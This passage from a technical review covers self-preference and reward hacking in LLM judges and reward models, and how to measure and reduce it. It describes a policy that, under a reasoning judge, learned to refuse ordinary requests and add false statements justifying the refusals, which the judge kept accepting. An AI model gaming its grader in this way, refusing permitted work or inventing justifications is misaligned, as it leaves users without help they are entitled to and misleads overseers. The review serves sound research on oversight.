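Most of the damage came from letting the grader change along with the policy. Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which a frozen judge did all the grading after the same first round. When 72.1% of the initial grades matched GPT-5's, quality fell another 12.8 points over the next two rounds if the model kept grading itself, and 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When 17.0% matched, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Developers monitoring this kind of training should therefore score every checkpoint with a frozen copy of the original grader, because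 the current grader's standards may have changed.

Fidelity has a weakness as a warning sign because agreement rises as a policy improves, even if the grading gets no better. At the start, a grader that passed every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 on 89.9% of them, more than the model's 84.8%. Counting the bad answers that the model passes would be more informative, for the same reason that a judge's harmful rate is more informative than its overall accuracy.

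Since the flipped grades were random, grading errors alone were enough to cause these collapses, without any preference for familiar text. Zhu and colleagues also caused collapses by changing only the training prompts, which in one case cut the share of Llama 3.2 3B's answers that GPT-5 passed from 88.6% to 32.1%. This change was also meant to make the model's grading less reliable, and the experiment doesn't show that the model came to prefer its own style.

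Two older studies found related problems without any training, by having a model revise its text repeatedly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had one language model edit essays while the same model, as judge, supplied scores and comments. The judge's scores drifted away from human judgement, and how far depended on the model's size and whether the writer and the judge saw the same conversation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied six models on translation, constrained writing and maths. Repeated revision made the text more fluent and easier to understand, but it also increased the models' bias towards their own output. Of the results on self-grading, this one best fits the idea that judges prefer familiar text, though smoother text could also have hidden mistakes from the judge.

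### A second judge that made the same mistake

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows through training experiments how the warning sign can appear and how it can fail to appear. GPT-oss-120B scored a large set of answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to give the same scores. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. At intervals during training, GPT-oss-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

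The gap opened for judges of every size when they gave a score without reasoning first. Larger judges only delayed the collapse in GPT-oss-120B's scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it, and neither did a list of criteria that GPT-oss-120B had written for each prompt.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, however, both scores rose. GPT-oss-120B's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers; the two curves alone would have suggested that the training had worked. A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add false statements justifying the refusal. It did this in every one of the more than 100 examples they inspected, and GPT-oss-120B kept accepting the statements even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against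 them.

On the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the same policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

This error came from the judges accepting false statements as true, not from a preference for style. Nothing suggests that the refusals were more familiar to them than real answers. A developer tracking only perplexity, length and use of lists could have missed the problem, but a person who read a handful of the answers would have noticed at once that the policy wasn't doing what users asked.

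The judges' accuracy before training gave no hint of these outcomes. Their agreement with GPT-oss-120B on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-oss-120B | GPT-oss-120B's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.897 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3 8B, taught to reason by reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Collapsed |
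| Qwen3 4B, also taught to imitate GPT-oss-120B's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |

The last two judges agreed with GPT-oss-120B equally well, and both reasoned before scoring, but only the 4B judge had learned from GPT-oss-120B's reasoning. A policy that learned to mislead the 4B judge could also mislead GPT-oss-120B. GPT-oss-120B had supplied the labels and reasoning used to train that judge, so it was never an independent check. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it also comes from OpenAI, and a judge from another company might have scored the policy differently.

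### Why graders share a taste

Choosing a second grader from another company removes only some of the influences the two graders share, because language models learn from much of the same public text. Preference leakage can also carry a style, and a judge's bias toward it, from one company's models to another's. Reward models often share preference data too, as did the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

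Judges from different companies share some biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their controlled pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the three judges departed from people's preferences most on length and vagueness, and they preferred vague answers much more strongly than people did. Because the study reports only averages for these judges, one may have been closer to people than the others. Still, if a policy learned to write long, vague answers to please Gemini as its grader, GPT-4o and Claude would be poor choices for detecting this. Żatuchin also found that all five models in his study favoured AI-written product descriptions over human ones.

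Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they share, so a small budget is better spent testing the second grader before training starts. The developer collects pairs on which people disagree with the training grader and counts how often the second grader agrees with it. If the two graders agree on 80 out of 100 such pairs, the second will miss most of what the policy might exploit. If the second grader agrees with people on most of the pairs, it is useful for detecting at least the kinds of error in that sample, though the policy may still find new kinds.

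The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests that human raters may also share AI graders' preference for familiar text. If a policy exploits that preference, the training grader, the second grader and the human raters may all give it higher scores. Questions with checkable answers would at least show whether correctness had changed, and the measures of variety and perplexity would show that the writing had become more typical.

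### GPT-5 and literary nonsense

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory involves fiction written by OpenAI's GPT-5. In August 2025, soon after the model's release, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that its stories contained impressive-sounding phrases that made little sense, and that Anthropic's Claude still rated such prose as literature. He suggested that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would score highly, whether or not people found it coherent.

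Heilig later tested the judging separately. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as technical jargon, and repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each out of 10. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void". Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' rating of it.

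These ratings are evidence of how GPT-5 judges stories, but they don't show how it learned to write them. OpenAI might have trained it on AI judges' scores, as Heilig supposes, but human raters who skimmed the stories could also have rewarded striking phrases. Or GPT-5 may have learned from its training text that dense, strange imagery is a mark of serious literature, and applied that to both writing and judging. Its writing and judging would then match even though neither had shaped the other. Heilig also found the effect in successive versions of GPT-5, and he thinks models may pass it on by judging one another's work. Similar training data for each version would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could test Heilig's conjecture about training by having people and AI judges rate stories from checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. The conjecture would have strong support if the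 odd phrases became common only during that stage, and became more common as the AI judge's score rose.

Low perplexity probably doesn't explain the ratings. A string of rare, mostly unrelated words should be harder to predict than a sentence about a man in the rain, so a judge that rewarded predictable text should have rated the plain sentence higher. GPT-5 seems instead to reward surface signs of literary writing. Those signs may be familiar in another sense, if they resemble GPT-5's own fiction, but measuring that would require its token probabilities.

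Another experiment suggests that AI judges respond to more than fancy words. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had a language model rate 30 texts, ranging from work by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts, and then rate damaged versions. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the ratings by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for damaging the structure and 2.3 for removing the author's voice. This can be consistent with Heilig's result, because removing rare words from a well-made text leaves its structure and much of its voice, whereas Heilig's additions made a bare text seem to have a voice. Moëll also found that the model's stated reasons didn't always match its scoring, so asking a judge to explain its scores is a poor way to find out what a policy has exploited.

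The same trick may work on people. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in Heilig's work, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people were that different. Testing this would require human ratings of the same sentences Heilig used.

Heilig also noticed that after he published his first test phrases, GPT began to call some of them a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had changed the model to recognise them. If so, a good result on the published phrases would no longer show that the weakness was fixed. The same could happen to any fixed set of test prompts, so developers should keep theirs private and write some new ones for each round of training.

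## Reducing the preference for familiar text

The remedy depends on why the grader favours familiar text. If it overlooks bugs in its own code because they are hard to find, it needs better judgement, and changing the style of its answers won't help much. No remedy is needed if the familiar answer is really better.

| Likely cause | Remedies for a judge | Remedies for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
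| Plain error on hard questions | A more accurate judge; reasoning before the verdict | More accurate labels |
| A bias peculiar to one model | A judge from another family; a panel | Labels from people or several model families |
| Familiar style | Scoring separate dimensions; replacing words with synonyms | Counterfactual training pairs; a penalty on named features; correction of internal features |
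| Low perplexity | Examples in which likelihood misled the judge | A perplexity correction |

### Choosing a different judge

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for judges that need no correction. They had versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, then kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders:

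bias = (rate of picking its own answer in both orders) − (rate of picking a preselected answer by another model in both orders)

The second rate comes from pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. Bias ranged from 0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart, and thirteen picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these thirteen, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured other models, and three (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B) were roughly neutral.

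Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a judge that performs well on the task itself, because it will have fewer wrong answers of its own to favour. That should reduce bad votes, but Yang and colleagues' results show that a competent judge isn't necessarily neutral, so developers need to test for both competence and neutrality.

A judge should also not grade models related to it. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5 was almost 12 times as likely to overlook a failure by GPT-oss-120B, a related model, as one by an unrelated model. Subtle bugs may explain part of this difference, as they did for GPT-5's own programs.

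### Panels from several model families

A panel takes a majority vote, so one judge's bias matters only when enough other judges make the same mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 38% of its own failures, and four other judges each wrongly pass 10% of them. If their errors are independent, the panel passes only about 2% of those failures.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel made up of the largest model from each of five families. On programming, they compared each member's self-preference ratio with the panel's ratio for the same member's programs:

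| Panel member | Ratio when judging alone | Panel's ratio for that member's programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first four changes are statistically significant. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so its favouritism alone can't explain the remaining 4.18. At least two other judges must have passed each of those failures, probably because the bugs were subtle. The low ratios for Llama and Gemma may mean that their bugs were easy to spot. On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes there was significant.

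The five judges' errors were correlated. On tests that every model had failed, where any "pass" is a mistake, the judges agreed more often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for programming and 0.31 for IFEval).

Pombal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a panel's members matters most and the variety of model families matters less. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's vote. That average was also higher in panels with more accurate members. Developers should therefore test the panel as a whole.

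A five-member panel needs five verdicts for every answer. On IFEval, dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference. This could make a benchmark less useful, though, since the disputed criteria may be the ones that separate the best models.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict, judges that reasoned step by step first, and judges trained to reason at length. Harmful self-preference fell with step-by-step reasoning and was lowest with long reasoning. The relative drop was larger for maths and programming than for general knowledge. However, the long-reasoning judges were different models, trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, so their training may explain part of the difference.

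The mixed results that Roytburg and colleagues found with reasoning, and the lack of any reduction in Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, can be consistent with this drop because the three studies measured different things. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 55% of the time, and reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 25%:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
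|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate (Chen and colleagues) | 60% | 30% |
| Excess over other models' wrong answers (Roytburg and colleagues) | 5 points | 5 points |
| Ratio (Pombal and colleagues) | 1.09 | 1.20 |

The judge has become much more accurate, but its extra support for its own answers hasn't changed.

The IFEval evidence is also imprecise. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but each 95% confidence interval ran from below 1 to above 2.5, so a moderate reduction could have gone unnoticed. Yang and colleagues found that asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes raised bias slightly. Reasoning is therefore worth its extra cost when a judge makes too many mistakes, but developers shouldn't rely on it to remove favouritism.

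### Scoring separate dimensions

A judge that prefers the style of an answer may also rate its other qualities more highly. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by making the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons wins overall.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the four most self-preferring of their 20 judges. They report that bias fell by 31.5% on average and that the reduction was significant for all four. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was about 19% if the 31.5% is the mean of the four percentage reductions, or about 10% if it is the percentage reduction in mean bias.

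The measured bias could also fall without any change in favouritism, because the measure counts only choices that stay the same in both orders. LongCat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the preselected answers. If the new prompt made 30% of those choices flip with the order, the rates would fall to 51.9% and 30.4%, and the measured bias would drop from 0.307 to 0.215. A retest should therefore report both rates and the number of flips.

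Yang and colleagues checked that the judges could still recognise clearly better answers, but they used pairs at least 2.5 points apart, so the check could miss a loss of accuracy on close pairs. They also describe their original judging method in two ways, once as a single choice between answers and once as separate scores for each answer, so it is harder to tell which change reduced the bias.

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always help. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria together. Yang and colleagues' method also requires more computation than a single choice.

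### Examples in which likelihood misled the judge

Ohi and colleagues tried to correct a judge's preference for likely text by showing it some of its worst mistakes. They ranked texts that people had already scored by

|L + U|

where L is the text's log-likelihood and U is the judge's score minus the human score, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A likely text that the judge overrated might have L = 0.8 and U = 0.7, giving 1.5. An equally likely text that it underrated, with U = −0.7, would get only 0.1. Ohi and colleagues put the eight highest-ranked examples in the prompt with their human scores. For comparison, the original prompt had eight random examples.

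| Judge and task | Likelihood bias: random examples | Selected examples | Agreement with people: random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sentences from data | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, sentences from data | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar correction | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B, grammar correction | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

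Bias fell and agreement with people rose in every row, although few of the changes were clearly significant. The rise in agreement is encouraging because a judge that had only become more erratic would agree with people less. But the selected examples were also cases the judge had got badly wrong, and seeing such cases might help regardless of their likelihood. A better comparison would have used eight equally bad mistakes that were unrelated to likelihood.

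The method needs texts with human scores, and eight examples may take up too much of the prompt if the answers are long. Ohi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the judge could avoid the length problem.

### Counterfactual training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to penalize unwanted habits, such as heavy jargon. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given habit and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained existing reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

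On average, the reward models disagreed with most people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often people and reward models preferred the answer with the habit shrank from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Disagreement fell on average but rose for two habits. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't overvalued structure or flattery before, so training against these habits moved them away from human preferences. Developers should target only the habits that a reward model overvalues.

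GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so the reward models may also have learned to mark down GPT-4o's phrasing. To reduce a preference for familiar text, a developer could use the same method but rewrite rejected answers in the style the reward model favours. The model that rewrites them should also rewrite the chosen answers in a neutral style, so that traces of rewriting don't reveal which answer to reject.

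### Penalising named shortcuts

Ye and colleagues, who studied shortcuts in reward models, changed the training loss instead of the data. In simplified form, their loss for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B is

loss = −log σ( r(A) − r(B) − λ₁ × similarity ) + λ₂ × Σ (correlation between score and shortcut)²

where σ turns a difference in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability. The similarity is highest when the two answers have the same length, tone and other listed features. In such a pair these shortcuts can't explain why labellers preferred A, and the first term makes the reward model work harder to separate the answers. If A leads by 1, the similarity is 1 and λ₁ is 0.1, training treats the lead as 0.9. The second term penalises scores that rise or fall with a shortcut across a batch of answers.

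The resulting reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model with the same base. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.0%, just ahead of Skywork's 70.1%. On the hardest comparisons, it scored 46.9%, below the best rival's 53.0%. The scores it gave to answers had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Ye and colleagues also used their method to train policies, which had higher win rates and gave answers of moderate length.

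Developers have to name each shortcut in advance. Ye and colleagues used simple programs to measure features such as length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o to rate flattery, creativity and helpfulness. Using GPT-4o adds cost and may bring in that model's own preferences. Penalising any correlation between the score and creativity or helpfulness also seems risky, because users usually want both. Perplexity wasn't included and would be easy to add, but forcing its correlation with the score to zero would be a mistake if good answers really are more predictable.

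### Correcting internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's internal state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used these features to correct scores without retraining the reward model. The researchers began with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly, then reworded both answers, trying to preserve their meaning, until the ranking flipped.

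They tried two remedies. One suppressed the features that became most overactive after rewording. The other learned a small adjustment to the score from all the features. Training encouraged this adjustment to restore the correct ranking for reworded pairs and to stay near zero for the originals. The results for paraphrased answers about harmlessness were:

| Reward model | Remedy | Original pairs correct | Paraphrased pairs correct | RewardBench 2 |
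|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 100% | 0% | 87.0% |
| | Suppressing features | 85.8% | 29.5% | 81.4% |
| | Learned adjustment | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | None | 100% | 0% | 83.0% |
| | Suppressing features | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| | Learned adjustment | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |

The 100% and 0% figures result from how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppressing features corrected more of the paraphrased pairs but seriously damaged performance elsewhere, especially for the Qwen-based model. The learned adjustment preserved general performance but left most of the paraphrased pairs wrong. It corrected far more pairs, 81.3% and 95.2%, when the researchers had flipped the ranking by adding stock phrases, such as a warning that the answer might be harmful.

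Paraphrasing is closer to the problem of familiar text, but the study didn't test whether reward models preferred familiar wording. Testing this would require pairs of the same answer in familiar and unfamiliar wording. The method requires a trained autoencoder and access to the reward model's internal state.

### Subtracting a perplexity term

If a grader gives extra credit for low perplexity, the obvious remedy is to take that credit away. With average surprise per token, the additive score used earlier to model training becomes

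r = q − α log P

where q is quality, α the weight on familiarity and P the perplexity. A correction of size β gives

corrected score = r + β log P = q + (β − α) log P

If β equals α, only quality remains. If β is larger, the corrected score rewards text for being hard to predict.

The table shows three invented answers, with α at 0.57, the value that Zhang and colleagues estimated from human ratings:

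| Answer | Quality | Perplexity | No correction | β = 0.57 | β = 1.07 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and plainly worded | 2 | 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 3.02 |
| Good but unusual | 2 | 5 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.50 |
| Scrambled words | 0 | 150 | −2.86 | 0.00 | 2.51 | 4.66 |

The correct value of β gives the two good answers equal scores. At β = 1.07, scrambled words score almost as high as the plain answer, and at β = 1.5 they score much higher.

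A regression of scores on log perplexity alone can overstate the grader's bias, because clear answers tend to be both better and more predictable. Suppose that for every unit of log perplexity, the bias lowers scores by 0.57 and lower quality lowers them by another 0.5. The regression would combine the two effects and give 1.07. Using that figure to correct the scores would remove credit that clear answers had earned.

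Even a small excess of β over α is dangerous in training, because a policy can produce far stranger text than any in the developer's data. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, tokens drawn uniformly at random have an expected surprise of at least log(128,000), or 11.8 nats per token. If such text has a quality of 0, it will outscore both good answers once β exceeds α by about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of α ranged from 0.46 to 0.65, which is a spread nearly as large as that margin. A policy can also do damage with less extreme text, since even modest attempts to make stories less predictable produced incoherent ones.

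A cap removes this incentive. The developer chooses P₀, a perplexity typical of good answers, and corrects only answers below it:

corrected score = r − β × max(0, log(P₀ / P))

With P₀ at 5 and β at 0.57, both good answers score 1.08 and the scrambled words stay at −2.86. Increasing β to 1.5 doesn't raise the scrambled words' score, but it unfairly lowers the plain answer's score to 0.61. This version still needs to be tested in training, and it can't be used with judges whose token probabilities are private.

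The correction should depend on what the grader is assessing. Likelihood is a better guide to fluency than to relevance, so a developer who scores the two separately could correct only the relevance score.

### The order in which to try them

Every retest should measure accuracy as well as bias. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time. If a new prompt made it answer half of all questions at random, the rates would become 55% and 45%. Its measured bias would halve from 20 points to 10, but its accuracy on questions it used to get right 80% of the time would fall to 65%.

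The developer should therefore set aside pairs with answer keys or human verdicts, including close ones, and use the same pairs before and after each change. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison with other models' wrong answers can then separate favouritism from error. It makes sense to start with the remedies that are cheapest and easiest to undo:

1. Replace the judge, or stop it from grading its own family. Test the new judge for accuracy and for favouritism towards its own relatives.
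2. Change the prompt. Add reasoning if the judge makes many mistakes, separate dimensions if it seems swayed by style, or corrective examples if it overrates likely text. Retest on pairs that didn't supply any of the examples, and count how often verdicts flip with the order.
3. Use a panel if one judge's bias remains. Test the panel's vote on answers from each member's family, and have people check cases in which the members agree.
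4. For a reward model, add counterfactual pairs for the habits it overvalues. Compare it with people on every habit, including those that the new pairs didn't target.
5. If that isn't enough, try a penalty on named features or a learned adjustment to internal features. Retest on kinds of rewording that weren't used in training, and on a general benchmark.
6. Try a capped perplexity correction last. Score scrambled text and random tokens to make sure that neither gains, then train a policy briefly and have people read its answers, because it may find strange text that the developer didn't think to test.
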